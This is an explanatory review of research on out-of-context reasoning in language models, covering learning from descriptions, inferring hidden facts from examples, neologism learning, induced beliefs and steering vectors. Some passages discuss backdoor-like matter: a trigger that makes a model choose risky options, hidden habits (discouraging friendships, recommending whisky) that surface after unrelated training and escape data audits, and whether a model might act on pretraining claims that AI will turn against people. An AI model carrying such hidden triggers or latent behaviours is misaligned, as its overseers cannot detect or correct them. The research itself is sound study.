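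Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared activations to test whether the method had given the model a single record of each fact that it could use in both directions. The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model had probably stored each direction separately, although their test could have missed a more complicated link. Separate storage would mean that a model can learn to define the whatpu and separately learn to name it when someone asks for small furry animals from Tanzania.

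### Recognising a chatbot from its replies

Suppose you know of three chatbots, and only one of them, Pangolin, speaks German. If an unidentified chatbot replies in German, Pangolin is a good guess. This kind of reasoning is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It isn't logically valid, because another chatbot might speak German too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models can make such guesses when the descriptions of the chatbots are in their training data and only the replies are in the prompt.

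The researchers used Pangolin, a version of Albatross that answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and a new chatbot called Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers that described each chatbot, again without sample replies. Each test began with a conversation in which the model appeared to have already replied in the style of one chatbot. The researchers then asked the model what its name was and how it behaved.

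After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and gave each of the other names less than 1% of the time. But it had already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the examples strengthened a tendency it already had. It failed to identify the other two chatbots. After replies full of words beginning with vowels, it even named Axolotl less often than before. Imran and colleagues suggest that the other names may be harder to produce because they consist of more tokens, but this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour better than the other chatbots' behaviour.

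GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of abduction for any of the three chatbots. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, as expected, because the prompt included the chatbot's replies but not its name.

Even the success with Pangolin has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have identified the replies as German and then retrieved the matching chatbot. Or training may have placed "Pangolin" and "German" close together inside the network, so that German text made the name more probable. To distinguish these explanations, Imran and colleagues propose asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. A model that reasons in steps should be able to answer this, but not one that relies on closeness alone.

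### Descriptions that take effect later

A model may show no sign of a described behaviour and still pick it up unusually fast. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this with reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's highly scored replies more probable. They asked a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to write film reviews as Pangolin, and scored each reply *y* by

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

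where the first term runs from 0 for a negative review to 1 for a positive one, and the second is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and gave no hint of the bonus. A model trained on the descriptions was soon replying in German 88% of the time and reached an average score of 9.16. A control model, trained on the same documents minus those about Pangolin, never found the bonus and stayed at about 0.95. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces, and the description presumably made German replies just common enough.

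Imran and colleagues found something similar with Axolotl. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. The version that had also been trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while a version without them needed all seven. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

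The researchers hoped to show that GPT-4o learned faster because it had recognised itself as Axolotl, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o named Axolotl more often in the early rounds, but by the sixth it did so less often than before the first, while its replies still contained many words beginning with a vowel. The control version also had no fine-tuning on descriptions of any kind, which weakens the comparison. The description training had made replies shorter, and the researchers don't know how this affected the results. A control trained on descriptions of some other chatbot would have given clearer evidence.

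The delay is much more striking in a study of newer models. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The training data included 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text.

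After this training, the models showed almost none of these habits. The test questions covered topics such as the model's favourite tree and never mentioned Acaciawl, so they didn't cue the model to act as the character, as the Pangolin prompts had. The researchers then trained the models to show one habit, such as naming the owl as their favourite animal. The other habit also appeared, in 23% to 93% of replies depending on the character and the model. Models that hadn't been trained on the documents picked up only the habit targeted by the same training. The second habit also appeared without further training, in 45% to 56% of replies, when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told Qwen to show the first.

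The effect was also fairly specific. Training Qwen to prefer cats produced no preference for acacias, and training it to prefer eagles produced one in only 9% of replies. But the instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents included the claim that anyone with a different favourite animal also has a different favourite tree, so the model may have learned this restriction from the text instead of working it out. Some of the documents were excerpts from novels in which the character shows both habits, so the training text, unlike the Pangolin text, wasn't limited to descriptions.

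In a last experiment, Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. They trained Qwen on both sets of documents, then on rubber-duck explanations alone. The model then recommended whisky in 64% of its replies to questions meant to elicit this. An automated check of the whole training set had found no document that described both the rubber-duck style and the whisky recommendations.

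## A hidden city and an invented word, taught by examples alone

The text about Pangolin described a chatbot but never showed its replies. Researchers have also tried the opposite, training a model on many examples without stating what they have in common. If the model can then name the common feature, it has learned something that no sentence in the training text stated.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these and known cities. One document gives the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 km, and another places City 50337 north of Kinshasa. No document identifies City 50337 as Paris. The researchers then asked the model which city it was and what people eat there, with no distances in the prompt. This is out-of-context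 reasoning, as with Pangolin, but here the model has to work out the fact before it can use it.

### Finding Paris from distances

In another document, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The point on Earth farthest from Sydney is about 20,000 km away, in the Atlantic near the Azores, so the city must lie on a ring about 3,100 km from that point. The ring crosses western Europe and north-west Africa. The distance from Santiago gives a second ring, which meets the first in western Europe and runs almost parallel to it there. Treutlein and colleagues had shifted every distance at random by up to 200 km, so both Paris and London fit.

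A made-up third distance, 6,500 km from Nairobi, would rule out London, which is about 6,800 km from Nairobi and too far even with the random shift. Paris, at just under 6,500 km, would still fit. Brussels also fits all three distances, so a careful reader would want more documents. GPT-3.5 had 5,045 documents for each hidden city, covering 500 known cities in several wordings. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no single document was enough to identify it.

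Over ten training runs, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. It was also asked to pick a typical food from five options, four of which came from nearby countries. It gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The training text never mentioned food, so the model had to combine the city's identity with what it had learned about France in pretraining.

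The task was easier than it sounds, partly because the system prompt told the model that each code stood for a real city. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, it settled on Istanbul, even after the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose large, well-known cities to get around this bias, so the 56% would probably be much lower for a random town.

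Putting the documents in the prompt worked less well than training on them. With up to 200 distances and directions in the prompt, and no chance to write out its reasoning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on questions about the cities. The prompt had worked better than training for reversed questions about Daphne Barrington's film, but reversing a fact takes one step once the sentence is in the prompt, while locating a city requires combining many numbers. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model had seen far more documents, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 after the same fine-tuning. The newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the documents in the prompt, but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

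In another of their experiments, a single example gave almost no information. Each document reported the result of one coin flip, and the biased coins had a bias of either 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the training run. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When the researchers asked for the bias, every model preferred the answer 0.8, but models trained on the 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly. This difference showed that the models had learned something about the bias, and it was enough to identify the right one for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

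The coins and cities had names. In a harder version, the model learned to produce outputs from two arithmetic rules, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*, that the text never named. It reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, but identified the rules only somewhat more often than the baseline. A name may help because the model can attach its knowledge to it.

### Training a single word

A language model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the network calculates with. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one invented word to the table of the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained no parameters except that word's embedding. They call this neologism learning.

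Suppose the word is "blick" and should mean "short". The researchers took 700 questions and had a stronger model answer them under the instruction "Be as concise as possible." They then removed the instruction and put "Give me a blick answer" in its place. In its simplest form, training looks for the embedding *E* that makes these answers most probable:

$$\min_{E} \; -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x_j;\, E, \theta)$$

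Here *x* is a question containing the new word, *y* is the answer, and θ is the set of original parameters, which stay fixed. This is the ordinary training objective, applied to a single list of numbers. A version that also made Gemma's usual answers less probable worked better and produced the main results.

The researchers taught seven behaviours in this way, from brevity to flattery, and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each word closed:

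$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{usual}}{\text{training} - \text{usual}}$$

For example, Gemma's usual answers average 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence word average 1.2. A prompt that lowers Gemma's average to 15.8 sentences scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the words meant, a method they call self-verbalisation. They had trained one of the words on wrong answers, without giving Gemma a description of those answers. Gemma described the answers that go with this word as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

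Such an explanation could sound right but be made up. To test it, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They tried one-word synonyms and a longer explanation, which they produced by asking Gemma twelve questions about the word and having a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into an instruction.

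| Trained behaviour | New word | Long explanation | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

### Where explanation and behaviour part

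The gap is widest for the word that makes Gemma use "like" as often as possible. Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The researchers had started training the word's embedding from that of "single", so Gemma seems to have described the starting point and missed what training added. The same may have happened with the word for short answers. Its embedding started from that of "accurate", and Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

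Even the 32% may overstate the quality of Gemma's explanation. Its replies to the questionnaire were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini copied this habit into the instruction. I suspect the same happened with flattery. Gemma wrongly described its flattering answers in one reply as "almost robotic" and overly formal, but it complimented the user in others, and Gemini could have inferred the flattery from those compliments. The scores for long explanations therefore measure what a capable reader can learn from Gemma's replies, which may be more than Gemma can explain.

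A high score also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The training answers for the "wrong" word came from an instruction to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect. In the explanation, the instruction was to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, which may be why they scored 127%, but they are wrong in a different way from the training answers.

Conversely, an explanation can look wrong and still work. In an early experiment, Gemma defined the single-sentence word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about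 the work, "lack" captured the trained word's clipped tone better than a plain request for a single sentence did. The post also says that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they learned in this way.

A usable word should also work in new sentences. The trained words lost some of their effect when the researchers rephrased the request, and more when they combined two words in one prompt. Training on more varied sentences, including ones with "not", restored much of the effect, just as rewording had helped with Pangolin.

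Gemma learned much less from examples in the prompt. This was tested on five of the seven behaviours, with ten examples of each. Gemma averaged 46%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 96%. The advantage of training over prompting may therefore be specific to small models.

### Beliefs behind everyday reactions

A city and a style of answering are fairly simple things to infer. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests something more complicated. It draws on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. The paper tests whether a model that learns only the immediate thoughts also picks up the rest.

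The researchers chose six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the standpoint of each belief. At most 1.2% of the reactions for each belief contained a word naming it. The researchers fine-tuned ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one belief at a time. They then tested the models on a questionnaire, written by clinicians, that describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one per belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

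On the kinds of question that training had not covered, such as how to cope or why something happened, the models chose the trained belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often after training. The average rose from 16.7%, the share each of six equally popular beliefs would get, to between 31% and 41%, so the models still chose other beliefs on most items.

The trained belief made up 46–52% of the choices with the same positive or negative outlook, compared with an expected 33%. This suggests that the model had not merely become gloomier, which would have led it to choose all three negative beliefs more often. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". Among the negative beliefs, these were also the two that the clinicians who checked the questionnaire mixed up most often. Training only on the half of the sentences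 that revealed the belief least still shifted one model by 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 points for the more obvious half.

Presenting the reactions as someone else's thoughts weakened their influence but didn't remove it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet.

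Wu and colleagues also found effects outside the questionnaire. They gave the models factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both versions got right without this option, models trained on "incapable" gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that models trained on "capable" did. In one run of Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities were 9.8% and 3.1%. The phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 training replies for "incapable", so the models can hardly have copied it from there. Models trained on "worthless" were also less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on "worthy". Other predictions had less support. For instance, belief in being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behaviour.

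I am less sure that the questionnaire results show a belief, because a model might just have become more likely to produce certain sentences, whatever the situation. To check this, the researchers measured how probable each reply was after the neutral prompt "Say something." and subtracted that baseline. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others with the same outlook, so much of the change in this model had little to do with the situations. The "I don't know" result is stronger evidence that training on reactions did more than make certain sentences more likely.

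### Favourite teams and political opinions

People who know American politics might guess someone's political views from the sports teams they support, though not very reliably. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether a language model makes the same connection. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples that each named a team from the American South as a favourite, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. He predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal, and asked both to rate, from 0 to 9, their agreement with nine political positions.

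Both models changed many of their answers, but in similar ways and in no consistent political direction, so the predicted split didn't appear. Their answers were more supportive of gun rights and abortion than the original model's. Their ratings of support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, were often 0, where the original model's was 5.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, since the original model usually denies having any. Or they may have become less coherent. When asked to explain its full support for abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training a third model to name a favourite soup would help separate these effects from any effect of region.

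This is one small experiment, and several Southern states are on the coast, so the two lists may have overlapped. Still, the result is unsurprising given how little the examples imply. Thousands of distances leave only one reasonable answer, and every reaction in Wu's training text came from the same belief, but a list of favourite teams fits almost any set of political opinions. A model can name each team correctly without connecting it to politics, so training does little to teach the connection.

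### One direction added to the activations

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose a simple mechanism for some of these results. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains small extra matrices beside them. If *h* is the input to one part of the network and *W* its original matrix, the output becomes

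$$Wh + BAh$$

where *A* and *B* are the new matrices. The addition *BAh* could point in a different direction for every input. To see whether it did, Wang and colleagues compared the additions at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had come close to adding a fixed vector *v*, a list of numbers that pushes the activations in one direction:

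$$BAh \approx c\,v$$

The factor *c* sets the strength and can vary from token to token. Researchers call such a vector a steering vector. Wang and colleagues also trained one directly, without LoRA, and the model again learned to identify hidden cities and functions.

They hypothesise that the model already has an internal representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses for questions about geography, food and much else. Training finds a vector that pushes the activations for the code name towards that representation. This would explain why a model trained only on distances can answer questions about food. It also suggests how the model could combine the evidence without writing out any reasoning. Each distance adjusts the same vector slightly, and the vector that best fits all the distances is one that the rest of the network treats as Tokyo.

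Neologism learning fits this picture well, because the researchers trained only one vector for one word. Wu and colleagues also found partial support for it. They measured the direction in which training on a belief had shifted the model's activations for questions about immediate thoughts, then added that direction to the untrained model's activations. Its answers to the other kinds of question moved towards the belief too, but the largest shifts were only 30–60% of those from full training.

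The evidence for cities is weaker. When Wang and colleagues trained all the layers of Gemma, the model learned to predict distances but could hardly name the city. Training a single layer partly worked for Tokyo, but only when that layer was one of a few in the middle. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-3.5, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism produced the original result.

It is also unclear whether the vectors lead to the model's existing concept. For a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", which fit the behavior, but for Tokyo they were unrelated fragments such as "teger" and "URI". An obvious way to turn a code name into a known concept is to add the difference between the activations for the two names. This worked in early layers, but the trained vectors usually pointed in quite different directions from that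 difference, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. Several vectors can evidently have the same effect, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why training produces one rather than another.

Wang and colleagues also tried a task that seemed to need more than a fixed vector. The model had to make risky choices when a trigger was in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. A single vector, always added at the last token, was enough, perhaps because it made the model attend to the trigger. But neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed vector is enough for that kind of self-knowledge.

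## When a description and the examples disagree

The text about Pangolin contained only descriptions, and the text about City 50337 contained only examples. People write both about most subjects, and the two can disagree, as with the whatpus that are described as shy but steal food from picnic tables.

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, illustrate the problem with a language model asked to write a BBC weather report for London in 2050. The BBC reports in its training text all date from 2023 or earlier, so a model that continued their pattern would predict the temperatures of those years. But the training text also includes scientific papers that predict warming. Meinke and Evans also raise a safety question. If a chatbot saw only harmless replies in fine-tuning but had read in pretraining that AI systems will turn against people in 2028, would it follow the replies or the prediction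 in 2028?

### Refusals with stated exceptions

To test a simple case, Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small chatbot model from Meta, on 24 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with a body part or an object, such as an infected ear or a broken chair. In these exchanges, the chatbot refused to help with body parts, beginning its reply with "Sorry", and gave advice about objects, beginning with "Sure".

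In each training run, the researchers held back four body parts and four objects. The model saw no exchanges about these, only descriptions of how a chatbot should respond, each in 200 wordings. If the hip was held back, the descriptions might state that chatbots should always answer questions about hips. This would contradict what the examples as a whole suggest about hips, although it wouldn't contradict any single example, because none is about hips.

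The examples alone taught the pattern well. A model trained only on them chose the expected opening word for 95% of the held-back questions, and its median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. To measure what the descriptions added, Meinke and Evans compared this model, *D*, with a model *M* trained on the descriptions as well:

$$\text{effect} = s\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right)$$

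Each fraction is the odds of advice against refusal. The sign *s* is +1 if the description calls for advice and −1 if it calls for refusal, so a positive result always means the model moved toward the description. Shifts are measured in nats, and a shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.36. The descriptions therefore had some influence, but not much. According to the paper, a shift of this size would raise a 1% probability of "Sure" to 3%, but the correct figure is about 1.8%, because the shift multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by *e*^0.58 ≈ 1.79. Reaching 3% would take 1.12 nats, which is above the upper end of the confidence interval. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the effect would have little practical consequence.

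The average of 0.58 also reflects more than the effect of contradicting the examples, because half of the descriptions in each run agreed with the pattern, for instance by calling for refusals about another body part. Meinke and Evans balanced the descriptions so that a general drift towards advice or refusal would cancel out.

Adding descriptions of body parts and objects that did appear in the examples did not increase the effect beyond the margin of error; it was 0.42 nats. The addition might have helped by showing the model that such descriptions are accurate.

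### Were the models only matching words?

In a second experiment, Meinke and Evans compared models of different sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-2 models on 300 profiles of teachers. In some runs, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women, and in others it was the reverse. Descriptions then claimed that nearly all teachers in a particular country were women, or men. None of the profiles came from these countries.

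A model could appear to follow such a description without understanding it. If "Italy" and "female" often occur in the same sentence, "Female" may become more probable after "Italy" whatever the sentence means. The researchers therefore named the other gender in about half of the wordings, as in "There are scarcely any male teachers present in Italy". They also removed the shared words in several ways. The table gives the effect in nats for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models and both Llama-2 models.

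| Version | GPT-3, 0.4 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and question both name the country | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Question names the capital instead | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Description names a large city instead | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Description avoids "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

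All the effects are positive, though most shrink considerably when the description and the question have fewer words in common. In another version, the profiles gave the teacher's name before the gender, so the model had to choose a man's or a woman's name first. The effect on the smaller Llama-2 model was still 0.87 nats.

These results rule out matching identical words as the explanation. They are weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model may link Rome with Italy and "women" with "female" only because these words occur in similar texts. The negative wordings are stronger evidence. The descriptions mentioned both genders about equally often, so a model that had only connected Italy with words about gender would have linked it to both.

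Model size mattered less than expected. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the effect rose only from 0.31 to 0.52 nats, and the smaller Llama-2 model shifted more than the larger one. In the Pangolin experiments, by contrast, larger models acted on descriptions much more often. Results also differed more between model families than between sizes. If the probability of a female teacher started at 20%, a shift of 0.52 nats would raise it to about 30%, and 1.46 nats would raise it to about 52%. The paper's summary calls the effects small in absolute terms, which describes the refusal results better than Llama-2's results for teachers. But even 52% is far below the 90% or so that a model would give if its predictions simply matched the description.

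In this experiment, accurate descriptions of countries that did appear in the profiles increased the effect in all four original GPT-3 models and both Llama-2 models. These descriptions may have shown the models that the descriptions were worth using. The effect did not increase in davinci-002, a newer version of GPT-3, but the researchers tested that model in only four runs.

The researchers also tried monthly weather reports that became steadily rainier or sunnier from January to October, with descriptions that contradicted or supported the trend for November and December. The descriptions had an effect of 0.34 nats on the largest GPT-3 model, enough to raise a 20% chance of rain to 26%. When the weather alternated between even and odd years, the model continued the alternation into new years, and the descriptions had no measurable effect. With only four runs, it is hard to tell whether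 the strength of the pattern was the reason.

### Later fine-tuning studies

Two later studies compare descriptions with examples in training, but neither tests what happens when the two disagree. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on instructions for carrying out a procedure and found that a single instruction could replace up to 100 examples of the procedure being carried out. The models followed instructions learned in training less reliably than the same kind of instruction given in a prompt.

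In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), descriptions worked less well than demonstrations. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, here on documents about models that follow a charter of good behaviour. For two clauses of the charter, the researchers replaced the documents that demonstrated them with the same amount of text describing how models adhere to them. The benefit of midtraining for these clauses fell "by a factor of 0.73" for a GLM model and 0.35 for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. It isn't clear whether these figures are the share of the benefit that was lost or the share that remained.

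Instructions for a procedure almost fully determine the right answer. A general description of a model that behaves well leaves much more open, which may partly explain why it was a poor substitute for examples. Whether the description is likely to be right should also matter.

### What a description is worth in examples

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, precisely define the specificity and reliability of a description in a prompt. Specificity is how little the description leaves open, assuming it is about the right task. A step-by-step workflow is more specific than "Write this report as an accountant", which leaves most of the task open. Reliability is the probability *p* that the description is about the right task, since an instruction may be outdated or meant for something else.

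They measure a description's value by its effective sample size, the number of additional examples that would reduce the average error as much as the description does. If four examples and a description give the same average error as fourteen examples alone, the description is worth ten examples.

To calculate this value, they use linear regression, in which an output is a weighted sum of inputs plus some random noise. Imagine an appraiser who prices houses by five features, such as size and age, and gives each feature a fixed weight. An example is one house with its price. A description is a statement of the five weights, each of which may be off by a typical amount τ. The specificity is then the precision

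$$c = \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

so weights that are typically off by 0.1 have a precision of 100.

Suppose first that the description is certainly about the right appraiser. Someone who has seen no houses can only use the stated weights. The inputs have a variance of 1, so the error in each weight contributes τ² to the expected squared error of a predicted price. With *d* weights, the error is

$$d\tau^2 = \frac{d}{c} = \frac{5}{100} = 0.05$$

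Now suppose there is no description, only *t* houses with their prices, and nothing else is known about the weights. If the noise in each price has a variance of 1, the expected error is

$$\frac{d}{t-d-1} = \frac{5}{t-6}$$

If every example gave equal information about all the weights, this error would be 5/*t*. But the houses are chosen at random, so some combinations of features are poorly covered, and it takes *d* + 1 = 6 more houses to make up for this. The two errors are equal when 5/(*t* − 6) = 0.05, so *t* = 106. In general, a reliable description is worth about *c* + *d* + 1 examples to a reader who hasn't seen any examples yet.

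The calculation assumes that any weights were possible beforehand. The paper's numerical results instead assume that the weights vary from task to task with a variance of 10, called the baseline variance. This lowers the value only from 106 to 105.9.

### How doubt lowers the value and examples restore it

Suppose next that one description in ten is about some other appraiser, whose weights are unrelated. Before seeing any houses, the reader can't tell which descriptions these are. The best strategy is to hedge by using 90% of each stated weight, and the expected error becomes

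$$d\left[(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2 + p^2\tau^2\right] = 5\,[0.19 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 0.01] \approx 9.54$$

where τ₀² is the baseline variance. Without a description or any examples, the error would be 50, so the description still helps a great deal. But it was 0.05 when the description was certain to be right.

Very few examples are enough to reach an error of 9.54. Each house roughly determines one combination of the five weights, and each undetermined combination adds about 10 to the error. With four houses, one combination is undetermined and the error is a little over 10. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the doubtful description is worth about 4.7 examples, compared with 106 for the certain one.

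Making a description more precise hardly helps when it might be about the wrong appraiser, because that possibility causes nearly all the error. Raising the precision from 1 to 100 increases the value of such a description from 4.1 to 4.7 examples. When the description is certain to be about the right appraiser, the same change increases its value from 5.9 to 106 examples.

Examples restore most of the lost value because they show which descriptions are wrong. A description of the right appraiser predicts each price to within about 1, the size of the noise. One of the wrong appraiser is typically off by about 10. An ideal reader starts with the probability *p* and updates it by Bayes' rule:

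$$\pi_n = \frac{p L_1}{p L_1 + (1-p) L_0}$$

Here *L*₁ is the probability of the *n* observed prices if the description is about the right appraiser, and *L*₀ is their probability if it isn't. When the prices fit the stated weights, π rises and the reader can rely on those weights at full precision; otherwise, the reader can drop the description and use the houses alone.

| Description | Worth before any examples | Worth after 100 examples |
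|---|---|---|
| Certain, precision 100 | 106 | 103 |
| 90% reliable, precision 100 | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Certain, precision about 0.52 | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Certain, precision 100, but for only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

Before a learner sees any examples, a precise description that may be wrong can be as useful as a vague one that is certainly right. After 100 example houses, the vague description adds almost nothing to what the learner can infer from the houses. By then the precise description has usually proved correct, and it is more accurate than what the learner can infer from the houses alone.

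The doubtful description starts to regain its value only after a few examples. After three houses, it is worth 4.6 examples, slightly less than at the start, and after eight it is worth 18.5. With only three houses, a reader who discovers that the description is wrong still knows too little to price a house with five features, and these cases dominate the average error. In the long run the value approaches 89.9 rather than 100, because wrong descriptions contribute nothing even when the reader has identified them.

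Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people who write prompts should include examples with any instruction that may be wrong, so that the model can check the instruction against them.

They also trained small networks from scratch on such regression problems. The input contained the stated weights but not their precision or reliability, so the networks had to learn these during training. The networks came close to the ideal value, for instance 14.3 examples against 16.1 for a certain description with a precision of 10. But they kept the same level of reliance on descriptions when conditions changed. Networks trained with 10% wrong descriptions discounted every description by about 12%, even in a test where all were right. Networks trained only on correct descriptions kept relying on them in a test where 10% were wrong, and from six examples onwards they would have done better without any description.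 Training with 1% wrong descriptions was enough to prevent this.

### How language models compare with the ideal

For language models, Nguyen and colleagues chose a simpler task, so that the results would reflect how a model uses a description and not how well it does regression. The model sees a few numbers that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and has to predict the next one. The description is a sentence about where the unknown mean came from, for example a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. Since 60²/10² = 36, this sentence is as informative as 36 of the numbers. An ideal predictor combines the stated mean *m* with the average *ȳ* of the *n* numbers in those proportions:

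$$\frac{cm + n\bar{y}}{c+n}$$

If the stated mean is 510 and four numbers average 550, the best prediction is (36 × 510 + 4 × 550) / 40 = 514.

The researchers tested six models on 200 such problems. They ran five of them both with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering). The table shows the value of the description for four of the models, as the median over prompts with one, two and four numbers. In the last column, one description in ten was wrong, and the prompt included a warning about this.

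| Predictor | Description always right | One in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 35 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 10 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 35 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 28 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 35 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 2.0 | not tested |

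Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the ideal value from a correct description. The models had the information they needed, but gave the description too little weight. With reasoning, four of the six models predicted almost as well as the ideal. One of the four, Qwen3.5 9B, is missing from the table because its predictions without a description never became good enough for a comparison. Reasoning didn't help every model equally. The small model gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes, such as swapping the precision of the description with that of the numbers.

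For Claude Opus 4.6, the two runs differed only in reasoning, but for some other models they also differed in software or settings. A control test showed that the best models used the stated precision and didn't just copy an accurate mean. When the same descriptions gave a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, their value dropped to the equivalent of 13.7 examples for an ideal predictor, and to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning.

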